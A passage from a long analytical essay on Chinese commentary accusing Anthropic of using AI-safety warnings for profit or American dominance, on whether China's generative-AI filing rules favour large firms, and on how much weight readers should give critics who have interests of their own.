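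The next day, Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, wrote that he believed Amodei wanted to reduce the risks, but that Amodei also wanted the slowdown to serve as a cage for Chinese AI. Hu pointed out that Amodei had said so openly. This version of the hegemony charge is stronger than the commentary's because it rests on what Amodei asked for and doesn't treat his fear as fake. Hu was less careful by the end of the column, where he wrote that Amodei's heart held many dark things incompatible with science.

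His 13 September column on ifeng also used Sacks as an example of American hostility, placing him among the hawks and citing his statement to Bloomberg that Chinese AI was closing in and the United States had three to six months to act. Two days later, ifeng presented Sacks as a critic of the American AI giants and left out his wish to beat China.

### Anthropic's data

In August, the state-television account Yuyuantantian had called for distinguishing real security threats from mere competition. It next turned to privacy. According to United Daily News, the account told readers that using Anthropic was the same as handing data to the United States, and described the company as an "intelligence centre". It cited changes to Anthropic's privacy policy that allowed the company to train on conversations it had flagged for safety reasons, even if the user had opted out. It also cited job advertisements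 from July that listed Mandarin or Russian, experience of intelligence analysis and a top-secret American security clearance as preferred qualifications.

These details support a real concern, because Anthropic's own reports on distillation show how closely it can examine what users do. But a company that investigates foreign hackers would be expected to hire a Mandarin-speaking analyst with a clearance, so the job advertisements don't show that it spies on ordinary customers. The account's argument resembles OpenAI's complaint of March 2025 that Beijing could obtain DeepSeek's user data.

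The warning could also embarrass Chinese companies. Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing customer requests to Claude, and one of those requests apparently contained Chinese military surveillance data.

Yuyuantantian concluded that Anthropic collects the world's data, decides what counts as a threat and then turns its own safety standards into American ones. In this account, which combines the two readings, the company writes the rules and the country gains the power to impose them on others. Anthropic had made a similar argument in favour of American leadership. In a May 2026 paper on how the AI competition might look in 2028, it wrote that democracies must lead in AI and could "shape the rules and norms that govern these systems".

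### An article about money

On 18 September TMTPost published *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic") by Wang Hanxing (王汉星), of the self-media account 定焦One. Wang argues that Anthropic's safety campaign increasingly looks like a business, and supports this with more financial detail than She Zongming did in July. Citing SemiAnalysis, Wang writes that the company's annual recurring revenue was on course to rise from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $60 billion. Its gross margin might exceed 80%, excluding training costs and resellers' share.

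Like She Zongming, Wang argues that open models threaten this business, and adds that Anthropic's revenue would become more predictable if policy kept them away from business customers. This is a good explanation of how the company would benefit, but the evidence about motive is weaker. Wang notes that Anthropic's valuation on one private market passed $1 trillion soon after its February accusations of distillation, but the company's multiplying revenue is enough to explain a higher valuation.

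Wang also contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI. Sam Altman supported Amodei's call to slow down and confirmed that OpenAI would not list its shares that year, while Anthropic continued with its own listing. The contrast is awkward for Anthropic, but it also complicates the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe because they are about to sell shares, since Altman endorsed Amodei's warning while putting off OpenAI's sale.

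Wang is more careful about distillation than the commerce ministry is. The article reports that Alibaba had denied wrongdoing and that most of the other accused companies had not replied. It also notes that no independent party has verified Anthropic's figures, and that the most direct legal complaint would be breach of contract. Wang considers it significant that Anthropic wrote to senators and published reports instead of going first to court, where it would have to prove its case.

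The article ends with an American precedent, the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network. AT&T refused to allow it, saying that the company was responsible for protecting the network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission found that the device did no harm and that AT&T's blanket ban was unreasonable. The case is a fair warning against letting a dominant company decide what is safe. It also suggests an answer that Amodei might accept, since the regulator based its decision on whether the device did damage, and regulators could judge AI models the same way with a compulsory test.

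Wang never mentions Amodei's request for tighter chip controls or his sentence about America's lead. The article also contains evidence against a united American campaign. It reports that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer Kimi K3 on their platforms, in return for up to 30% of the revenue. These American companies would profit from a Chinese model that Anthropic had reason to fear. Wang ends by writing that the industry must guard against both loss of control and companies that use safety to exclude competitors.

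### From a company to a country

State media meanwhile widened the accusation. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in Global Times on 16 September, reported that Chinese experts saw the same aim behind Amodei's proposal and the opposition to it. Mike Johnson, speaker of the House of Representatives, had rejected a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished a version of the article as *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). In it, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua (马继华) predicted that no company would really slow down. Li Yong (李永), a trade researcher, called the slowdown a "packaged narrative" that capital uses to protect its own interests.

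The experts were right that both American camps want to stay ahead of China. President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while NDTV noted that he and Amodei agreed on preventing China from catching up. But, as with Sacks and Amodei in 2025, a shared aim can't explain why only one side wants to slow down. Trump's reaction also weakens the claim that the warning serves the American state, because the government kept the goal of beating China but rejected the warning. Ma's prediction can at least be tested. OpenAI's pauses in training that year count against it, although a pause after an accident is a smaller commitment than the one Amodei proposed.

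China Daily combined the two readings in a sentence quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It said the American companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The newspaper still welcomed the planned AI safety dialogue between the two governments, and argued that they should cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

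| Text | Commercial motive | American dominance | Danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times report, 13 September | Central | Also alleged | Real, according to Liu |
| *Global Times* commentary, 13 September | Not the main charge | Central | Real |
| Hu, 14 September | Alleged | Central | Real and urgent |
| Qi's report, 16 September | Alleged | Central | An excuse, according to Li Yong |
| China Daily | Alleged | Alleged | Real enough to require cooperation |
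| Wang in TMTPost, 18 September | Central | Not alleged | Real |

These texts did not soften the regulatory-capture critique, but state media made it part of a larger accusation of American hegemony. She Zongming's column had treated Anthropic's profits as the whole explanation, whereas state media used them to help explain why a company would assist Washington. TMTPost kept Anthropic as the target. Most of the writers conceded that the danger was real and mainly disputed the remedy and who would control it.

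The hegemony charge predates the essay. On 13 August, Huanqiu's very short video *10秒漫话世界｜搭得越高，摔得越惨* (2026) accused the United States of inventing stories about distillation to control discourse power in AI. By 10 October, China News Service was writing about the country as a whole in *美国AI霸权与数字殖民的实质与对全球危害* (2026), whose title refers to American "AI hegemony and digital colonialism". The article opens by accusing the United States of plundering data and blocking technology, and it uses the phrase 规则垄断 again.

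### The lead becomes an argument for slowing down

Western supporters of pacing gave Chinese critics more to quote that autumn. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argued on 29 October that the United States had a large enough lead to slow down, because it had about nine times China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six to seven months behind, and estimated that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not closely follow American ones. If American labs delayed their releases, Chinese labs would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might even grow.

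Both articles answer an American objection that a slowdown would help China, which Leavy (2026) had raised on the British site UnHerd in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. People who want Washington to slow down have to persuade officials who fear losing to China, so they would probably talk about the American lead whether or not they cared about it themselves. Still, someone looking for proof that slowing down is a plan to stay ahead could quote whole paragraphs from these articles.

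It is unclear how Chinese commentators received the White House accord, the voluntary agreement on AI controls that American companies signed at the end of September. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's pauses and postponed listing changed anyone's mind. Each could be read in more than one way. A critic could call the accord capture because the companies agreed to rules they found acceptable, or could take the US-China dialogue as a sign that Washington was not shutting Beijing out.

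Amodei returned to the subject with a second essay, which the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over, so that those companies would copy them. He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A Chinese columnist could quote the recruiting story as an admission that safety is a competitive tool, though the competition Amodei describes pushes his rivals to adopt the same safeguards. Unlike the Chinese commentators, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's standards were "still woefully inadequate" for the systems it was racing to build.

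## 2023–2026: Whether China's own filing rules favour large firms

Scholars at Fudan University objected that the compulsory safety tests Anthropic wanted would burden small developers most, but China has required its own tests since 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must submit it to the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, a procedure called filing (备案). If the capture critique also applies in China, one would expect filing to burden small firms more than large ones, and large firms to have helped write the rules.

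### What a developer has to file

The first layer of filing rules began before ChatGPT, with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, voices, images and virtual people) followed in January 2023. According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), both require an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase is broad enough to cover most services where people talk to one another or to a chatbot. According to *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues that compares Chinese and American rules, the provider explains the basic principles of its algorithm and displays the filing number on its platform.

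The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, added a heavier procedure for language models:

1. The developer describes the model, including its size, its architecture and the logic by which it retrieves and generates content.
2. It documents where the training data came from, shows that the data are legal, explains how it filtered out harmful material and reports the ratio of domestic to foreign data.
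3. It tests the model on a standard set of sensitive prompts, to show that the answers fit "Socialist Core Values" and don't threaten national security or social stability.
4. It applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national office completes the filing.

The third step looks most like a fixed cost. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, in which it told developers to build three question banks. The first had to contain at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The second had to contain at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample. The third had to contain another 500 that the model should answer, and it could refuse no more than 5% of a sample, so a developer could not pass by making its chatbot refuse every delicate subject.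 A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

These minimums were the same for a start-up as for Alibaba. If one person could write and check 50 questions a day (an invented figure), 3,000 questions would take 60 working days. That would be a negligible amount of work for Alibaba but a noticeable amount for a company with ten employees.

Local offices handle a lighter procedure, registration (登记), for apps that directly call a model its developer has already filed, usually through an API, which lets one program use another. The app must then show users the model's name and the filing or registration number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

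The 2023 measures don't cover research, or tools that a company offers only to its own staff. *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a law-firm guide on Mondaq, advises that a company normally needs a full filing if it runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public. Publishing weights for download does not count as offering a service, so on this reading the duty falls on whoever turns the weights into a product. California's SB 1047 would have put the main duties on the original developer.

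| What the company does | Procedure under the 2023 measures |
|---|---|
| Trains a model without offering it to the Chinese public | None |
| Gives an AI tool only to its own staff | None |
| Calls a filed model from its own public app | Registration |
| Runs an unfiled open-weight model for the public | Full filing |
| Retrains a filed model so heavily that it becomes a separate one | Probably full filing |
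| Sells to a closed group of business customers | Disputed |

The fifth row is a particular problem for small developers, because adapting an existing model is the cheap way to make a specialised one. Changing the prompts or connecting the model to a company's documents does not normally change its status. Retraining that alters its weights may do so, but according to the filing guide, no published rule sets how much retraining is enough. On the last row, lawyers disagree about whether a business customer is part of "the public", as Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, explains in *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026).

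### A small app and a large platform

The filing guide describes an unnamed company that added a question-and-answer feature to its product. The company called a model that another company had already filed instead of training its own, so it assumed that it had no procedure to complete. The local regulator disagreed and told it to correct the omission.

A company in that position probably has to register. It has to confirm that the model's filing is genuine, keep a record of the version and the contract, and prepare to moderate content, handle complaints and protect personal data. The guide recommends involving product, technical, legal, data-compliance and information-security staff. A large platform has a department for each of these, but two people at a start-up may have to do all the work.

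If the company trains its own model, it has to go through the full filing, and the wait is a burden as well as the work. In February 2026 officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A start-up with a year's cash and no other product to sell would spend a sixth of that cash during the wait. The figure comes from the city's own press conference and covers only Beijing, which has more experience with filings than anywhere else.

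Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the cost of a filing. Beijing has tried to lower that cost by opening four service stations that advise companies, test their models and check their applications without charge. This free help is worth most to firms that can't afford a compliance lawyer. In Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026), Li Degang (李德刚), a deputy director of the city's internet office, said the stations had greatly reduced the time and cost of filing, but he gave no cost figures. The city also reported about 30 training events for more than 1,800 companies.

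ByteDance, the company behind the Doubao chatbot, goes through the same full filing for its models but benefits more from it. Once ByteDance has filed a model, other companies that build on it can use the lighter procedure. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company used a ByteDance model for its in-car assistant, and Volvo used Doubao for a customer-service assistant. The firm describes building on a filed model as the main route for foreign companies because it saves them technical and procedural costs.

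Small Chinese developers can make the same saving, so the rules make it cheaper for them to launch an app and also give them a reason to rent a filed model rather than adapt their own. This brings customers to the owners of filed models. Those owners needn't be large companies, since DeepSeek is on the register too, but ByteDance and Alibaba also own the cloud services through which many customers use a model.

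### How many services have filed

The regulator's totals count separate services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) provides the figures up to the end of 2025, and the last row is derived from the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice.

| Period | New filings | Total filed | New registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
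| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 | 955 |

The pace of filings has increased. The regulator completed 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October.

These numbers make it hard to argue that filing reserves the market for a few firms. They are less useful for measuring how small firms fare. One company can file several services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the totals are not counts of models or companies. The totals also leave out firms that failed or gave up, including any small firm that dropped its plans after reading the requirements.

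No published count appears to give large firms' share of filed services, but the breakdown by city is better documented. Beijing had 325 filed services by 28 October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), or about 26% of the national total. That share may reflect good local help with filing, but Beijing also has many of the country's AI companies.

### Who helped to write the rules

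Large Chinese companies do have access to the people who make AI policy. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes how technology executives use seats in the national legislature and its advisory body. Robin Li of Baidu asked for rules that would speed up the commercial use of driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals on the digital economy and related subjects. Start-up founders would rarely have such seats.

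Companies also help write technical standards. The facial-recognition company SenseTime announced in 2020 that it would represent its branch of the industry in a new national body for AI standards. iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei also joined as committee members. Cheng and Lim think this work may let companies influence regulation in ways that help their market position.

This does not show that large firms wrote the filing rules. The executives' proposals concerned other subjects, and SenseTime's appointment came three years before the interim measures. The question banks come from a different body, the cybersecurity standards committee. It is unclear which companies drafted the filing standard, or whether any of them argued for requirements that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. A list of drafters would identify the companies but not show what they argued for. Their presence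 on it would be expected, because a regulator that wants a workable test has to consult people who build models.

The state also had its own reason for the rules. Beijing controlled what people could publish online long before it had an AI industry to protect, and testing chatbots for politically acceptable answers extends that control. Officials would probably have wanted the test even if every AI company had objected. Stigler's theory would explain a rule that the industry asked for, but the evidence here points more to one that the state wanted for itself and that large firms may find easier to comply with.

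### Whether newcomers have been kept out

Supporters of the Chinese system can point to the companies that have grown under it. According to valuations that Jernite and colleagues collected, DeepSeek was worth about $74 billion in August 2026 and Moonshot about $35 billion in July. Baidu, an established Chinese internet giant, had a market value of about $31 billion that September. Private valuations are less reliable than share prices, as Jernite and colleagues acknowledge, but it would be strange to call Baidu a protected incumbent when two younger rivals were worth more.

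The Chinese market for large models is also more crowded than the American one. Yacine Jernite and colleagues count twelve Chinese organisations that have trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters, against six in the United States. They attribute the higher Chinese count to competition law, shared research and cheaper training, among other things, so it doesn't show that the filing rules are harmless. Jernite works for Hugging Face, which has a stake in Chinese open models.

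However, DeepSeek and Moonshot don't represent small developers well, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also pay for 3,000 test questions. Any serious burden would fall on firms with a few dozen employees that want to adapt a model for lawyers or schools, and their difficulties wouldn't appear in a ranking of the largest models.

China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. The regulator completed only 240 filings in those six months, so nearly all the new companies must either not need a full filing, not have launched yet, or be ignoring the rules. UDN's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026) reported 1,255 AI investment deals in the same half-year. That was 78% of the number for all of 2025, but the deals raised 182% as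 much money, so the average deal was more than twice as large.

Local subsidies offset some of the cost. Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year (about $69 million) for developing and training models, and up to 100 million more to help pay for using them. The second fund could help a small app maker directly. But the larger fund covers costs that large developers also have, and Cheng and Lim don't show how either fund was divided between large and small firms.

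They also argue that local officials enforce AI rules selectively to attract important companies. Their examples are Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan, Meituan's delivery drones in Shenzhen and JD.com's drones in Shaanxi. All three companies are very large and won early access to a market because a city or province wanted them there, so these cases don't show that selective enforcement helps small firms. If officials treat filing in the same way, leniency would add to large firms' advantage.

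Small sellers have faced stricter enforcement. During a national campaign in 2025, Shanghai's regulator had 15 platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, remove unfiled and other prohibited AI products, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. So large platforms were policing products that smaller businesses sold or advertised on their sites. By June, they and other AI platforms had removed more than 2,700 AI agents.

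A second campaign began in April 2026 and made missing filings and registrations a priority. Its first phase acted against more than 14,000 AI products. That figure, which the law firm Merits & Tree also reports, covers all violations, not only missing filings and registrations. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 68 registrations in May and June, and the number rose to 224 in September and October. Many small companies had probably been operating without registering and decided that they no longer could.

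The filing rules most clearly keep out foreign firms. The 2023 measures let the regulator have services from abroad blocked if they don't comply, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal consider it impractical for a company to serve the Chinese public directly with a model based overseas. This benefits Chinese developers of every size, so it is closer to trade protection than to capture by large firms, much like OpenAI's proposal to keep Chinese models out of data centres in friendly countries.

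The rules probably burden small firms more in proportion to their size, at least when they want to offer their own model. The filing guide lists four questions that companies use to work out their duties, and none concerns revenue, staff or computing power. The evidence that large firms designed the rules for this purpose is much weaker.

### Who complains

It is unclear whether any prominent Chinese scholar or founder has publicly attacked the cost of filing. Law firms earn money by helping clients comply, so they have little reason to call the requirements excessive. Founders who need the regulator's approval for their next product have good reason to keep complaints private. A lack of public criticism would therefore be weak evidence that the burden is light. According to Merits & Tree, the state planning commission said in July 2026 that it was trying to speed up a general AI law, and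 the subject may come up more openly if China passes one.

The Chinese writers who accuse Anthropic of burdening its rivals cite its revenue, lobbying and planned share listing. None is known to have compared its proposals with China's filing rules. The comparison would be awkward because a ten-person Shanghai company with its own public chatbot would have fallen far below the thresholds in Anthropic's draft law of June 2026, but it has to take China's tests.

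Chinese chatbots already have to wait for approval, for two months on average in Beijing by the city's own account. This also complicates David Sacks's prediction that China would win if American models needed approval. Sacks could reply that the Chinese process delays less, since a developer such as Moonshot can probably publish a model's weights for the rest of the world while its chatbot awaits approval at home.

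## Why Western critics persuade, and whether the hegemony conclusion follows

If a Chinese official accused Anthropic of frightening people for profit, Chinese readers would learn very little about the company, because the official would probably say so whether or not it was true. The same accusation sounds more credible coming from David Sacks. He is an American who has worked in the White House and wants the United States to win the AI race, so he seems to be speaking against his own side. Chinese writers who quote him benefit from that impression, but it can be misleading.

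### Testimony against interest

An adviser who has always favoured a policy reveals little by recommending it, but if that adviser warns against it, something is probably wrong with it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues on these grounds that a biased adviser can alert political leaders to dangers in a way that a neutral one can't. The idea comes from a 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, who showed that it can be rational to consult mainly people who share your leanings.

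In *Media Bias and Influence* (2008), Knight and Chiang tested the idea on newspaper endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They used daily surveys of about 32,000 people to compare readers who answered before their newspaper endorsed a candidate with readers who answered afterwards. They estimated that the *New York Times*, which was always likely to support Al Gore, persuaded less than 1% of its readers by endorsing him in 2000. The *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* made more surprising endorsements, and each persuaded about 3%. The evidence is weaker when they allow for separate trends among each newspaper's readers, so local campaigning may explain part of the difference.

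Adam Berinsky found something similar for rumours. In May 2010 he randomly assigned 1,701 Americans to different news stories, or to none, about the false claim that President Obama's health reform would set up "death panels", according to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*. MIT News reports that 57% of attentive respondents rejected the rumour at the outset, compared with 60% after a correction from non-partisan organisations or a Democrat and 69% after one from a Republican, whose party opposed the reform. A week later, the differences between the groups had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant.

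Berinsky's Republican contradicted a rumour that helped his own party, whereas Sacks accused a company, Anthropic, whose policies he already opposed. Sacks looks like an insider to a Chinese reader who divides the world into China and America, but he and Anthropic are opponents in the dispute over AI rules. His charge was about as predictable as the *New York Times* endorsing Gore. It would have been surprising if he had said that Washington was using safety as a pretext to hold China back, but he is not known to have said that.

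### Foreign experts in the Chinese press

Chinese media quoted Westerners in this way long before the AI debate. In *Praise from the International Community*, Fang (2022) searched 31 major Chinese outlets from 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016 for foreign experts whose comments supported the Chinese government's policies or claims. He found 2,076 quotations from 723 people, of whom 41.2% were American and 11.2% British. The economist Joseph Stiglitz appeared 97 times, and in every outlet. Editors used some of his remarks to praise China's economy and others to criticize inequality in the United States.

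Fang also describes the use of "insider voices", which resembles how Chinese commentators use Sacks and Andrew Ng. During China's dispute with the Philippines over the South China Sea, at least four Chinese newspapers quoted a retired Filipino economist who thought Scarborough Shoal belonged to China. Party outlets carried an average of 67.2 foreign quotations each, against 44.7 for commercial ones. The Chinese-language *Global Times*, which Fang classes as a commercial tabloid, carried the most, with 358. Fang left out quotations critical of the government's performance, so his figures can't show what share of all foreign comment was favourable.

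The outlets rarely cited the original source, which makes it hard to check whether the experts said what was attributed to them. In 2019 *People's Daily* published a glowing article under the name of Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand, who denied writing it. The newspaper's staff had assembled it from an interview. The Chinese texts about Anthropic are often easier to check, because Sacks, LeCun and Ng made most of their accusations in public and in English.

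Fang assumes that Chinese readers trust a Harvard professor more than one from the Central Party School, but he doesn't test this. In *Internationalized Propaganda*, Wu (2025) ran a survey experiment in China on messages praising the government. Weak nationalists trusted praise from foreign sources that usually criticized the government, as the theory predicts, while strong nationalists preferred domestic sources. But when Wu compared foreign sources with one another, both groups found the message more credible from a friendly country or a known supporter. Further analysis suggests that differences between sources mattered little when people consciously weighed a message.

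The participants judged praise of China, not attacks on an American company, so the experiment doesn't directly test the AI case. But it does suggest that some readers may believe LeCun simply because they already like what he is saying, rather than because he seems independent.

### What one accusation is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a company's warnings are mainly commercial, and then hears someone accuse the company of this. All numbers here are invented for illustration. How much the accusation should change the reader's estimate depends on how much likelier the accuser would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

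| Who makes the accusation | Chance of making it if true | Chance of making it if false | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source that nearly always makes it | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| An insider with nothing to gain | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| An insider who gains from open models | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Suppose 100 companies issue such warnings, 30 of them mainly for commercial reasons. The disinterested insider accuses 18 of those 30 and wrongly accuses 14 of the other 70. The accusation is therefore true in 18 of 32 cases, which gives the figure of 0.56.

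The Chinese foreign ministry or a nationalist tabloid would belong near the top of the table. Jensen Huang of Nvidia belongs at the bottom, as LeCun did while he worked at Meta. Accusations like theirs should raise the reader's estimate only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.36. A disinterested insider who makes the same accusation is harder to find. Yao Shunyu, the former Anthropic researcher whom She Zongming quotes, made a different complaint.

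Three accusers who gain from open models would bring the reader's estimate to about 0.50 if each had reached the conclusion independently, but it would stay close to 0.36 if they were repeating one another. Agreement between Sacks and his podcast co-host Chamath Palihapitiya, for instance, is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

### An outlet that can always find a critic

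The calculation assumes that the reader happens to hear from one particular person, but journalists choose whom to quote. Suppose an outlet can search the public statements of 20 disinterested insiders, each as likely as the one in the table to have called the warnings mainly commercial. If the warnings are mainly commercial, at least one of the 20 has almost certainly said so. If they are not, the chance that at least one has said so is still about 99%. A reader who sees a single quotation should therefore keep the probability that the warnings are mainly commercial at 0.30. If the outlet had only five insiders to choose from, the quotation would raise that probability to 0.39.

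People often fail to allow for this. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed, and at least three numbers in all.

If the six numbers were 130, 110, 150, 90, 70 and 50, their average would be 100. A participant who saw the 130 and guessed high would then see 110, 150 and one low number, perhaps 70. The four numbers seen would average 115. Participants knew the computer's rule, so they could have worked out that both missing numbers were below 100, but many averaged only the numbers they saw. Reminding them to think about the missing numbers cut this error by about half.

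A Chinese reader can read only accurate quotations and still come away with the wrong impression. The Fudan University centre quoted seven critics of Anthropic's pause proposal and no supporters. Western safety advocates are also selective when they quote Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi to show that China fears superintelligence. Researchers who studied those scientists' safety association consider theirs a minority view in Chinese policy.

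Selection matters less when a critic offers an argument that readers can check. Security specialists complained in 2025 that Anthropic's espionage report contained no indicators of compromise, which anyone can check by reading the report. Readers can also judge Ng's comparison of AI models with electric motors on its reasoning, regardless of who quotes it.

### From benefit to motive

The claim that Anthropic would benefit from its proposals is the easiest of the four to defend, if the critic says which proposal and which competitors it would hurt. Chip controls would hurt Chinese competitors, and compulsory tests would mostly hurt large rivals that have done less testing.

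Showing that a company benefits from a policy is much easier than showing that the benefit is its motive, but American critics often infer the motive from the benefit as quickly as Chinese critics do. In August 2026 The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* suggested that the company's real motives "may be considerably more self-serving" than public safety. It argued that blocking competitors from distilling Claude could make a temporary lead in coding permanent. That benefit is plausible, but a company that sincerely feared the spread of dangerous capabilities would also try to stop distillation, so the policy is weak evidence of motive.

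The article also suggests that Anthropic is insisting on safeguards to win favour with a future Democratic administration. Two months earlier, the Fudan centre had read Amodei's policy essay as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. A company might try to please both parties, but the two accounts show how easily a critic can find a selfish reason for almost anything a company does.

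Cases where caution and profit conflict are more useful, and Anthropic's record in them is mixed. The company lost government business rather than remove its limits on surveillance and weapons, but it also dropped its promise not to train models without adequate safeguards, arguing that competitors would not stop. More widely, most leading labs lobbied against safety bills, which is evidence against a shared industry plan, but we can infer little from it about any one company.

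### From motive to exaggeration

She Zongming's maker of safes may care only about selling safes, but his motives don't affect whether there are burglars in the neighbourhood. Likewise, proof that Amodei had spoken about biological weapons only to raise Anthropic's share price wouldn't change a model's ability to help make them.

People can also exaggerate without a commercial plan. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, Ng describes people who began with mild warnings, received attention and praise for them, and gradually became more alarmist. He thinks some of them then kept going because they wanted to stay consistent with their earlier statements. If he is right, people can sincerely believe warnings that they exaggerate.

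Ng lists commercial incentives in the same letter, including attracting investors, winning publicity and selling compliance services. But he adds that any particular person's motives "are hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also discloses that he strongly supports open source. Chinese writers who cite him as evidence of Anthropic's motives are relying on him for a judgment he says is hard to make.

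A company's motive matters when outsiders have to take its evidence on trust. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos itself, so readers of its results can largely ignore what Anthropic wanted them to show. No independent party is known to have checked Anthropic's counts of distillation, or its claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the 2025 cyberattack. Here Anthropic resembles the interested insider in the table, because it gains if people believe these claims and might have made them on weaker evidence than a neutral investigator would require. The sensible response is to believe them less firmly and ask for the logs, but treating them as false would require separate evidence.

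By the same reasoning, a company deserves more trust when it says something against its own interests. For example, in March 2025 Anthropic wanted Washington to worry about DeepSeek, but it told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 did not itself have dangerous capabilities. A company's interests can also lead it to understate a risk, as when Anthropic played down a flaw in its own model after the June 2026 directive.

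### From the company to the American state

The best case for the hegemony reading is that companies and scientists issue many warnings, and the government chooses which ones to act on. Washington has rejected calls for a general slowdown, but it has restricted chip sales to China, and its June directive cut foreigners off from two American models on security grounds. If officials act mainly on the warnings that justify restricting foreigners, the resulting policies will favour America even if the warnings are sincere and true and there is no conspiracy.

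Amodei adds a stated aim to this pattern, since he said he expected the measures he recommended to widen America's lead. On this reading, his sincerity is largely irrelevant, because a Chinese laboratory that can't buy chips falls behind whatever the motive for the controls.

The main weakness of this case is that American policy didn't depend on the warnings. Washington imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and even Amodei defended them mainly on military grounds. A government that wants to stay ahead of China can restrict exports and otherwise let its companies build as fast as possible, whereas compulsory tests and agreed limits on the speed of development would bind American labs first.

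The government also resisted much of the safety campaign, and American opponents of safety rules invoke national dominance too. The American Conservative, for example, supports confronting China but argues that restricting open models and distillation at home might help China win.

The views of Chinese scientists are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the hegemony reading. Yao and Zeng have little to gain from American dominance, yet they share a fear that some state media commentators call a cover for it. They may gain international standing from joint statements with Western colleagues, so they aren't entirely disinterested, but they come closer than Sacks does to speaking against their own side.

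These objections are compatible with a limited version of the hegemony reading, in which Washington selectively uses safety concerns that are partly or wholly sincere. They count heavily against the stronger version, that people promote the warnings to preserve American dominance. A critic who has shown that Anthropic wants profits, or even that it wants America to lead, still has to show that this motive produced the warning or that officials needed the warning to act as they did.

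### What the critics and outlets stand to gain

A reader who discounts Anthropic's statements because of its interests has to discount the other speakers' too. Most of the Western critics compete with Anthropic, invest in or sell to its competitors, or oppose its policies. Chinese state media serve a government that wants access to chips, markets for Chinese open models and a larger say in the rules. Commercial outlets need readers. It is unclear whether the owners of ifeng or TMTPost also have investments in Chinese AI developers.

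If surprising statements deserve the most weight, then a reader should look for the points that each speaker conceded.

| Speaker | What one would expect the speaker to say | What the speaker conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | Fear of extinction helps companies that dislike open source | Some people who promote the fear are sincere |
| David Sacks | Anthropic wants rules that hurt its rivals | Limited transparency and auditing standards could be a good idea |
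| Sam Altman | Anthropic sells its models through fear | Amodei was right to call for a slower pace |
| Chinese-language *Global Times* | The slowdown plan protects American hegemony | Loss of control is a danger to all humanity |

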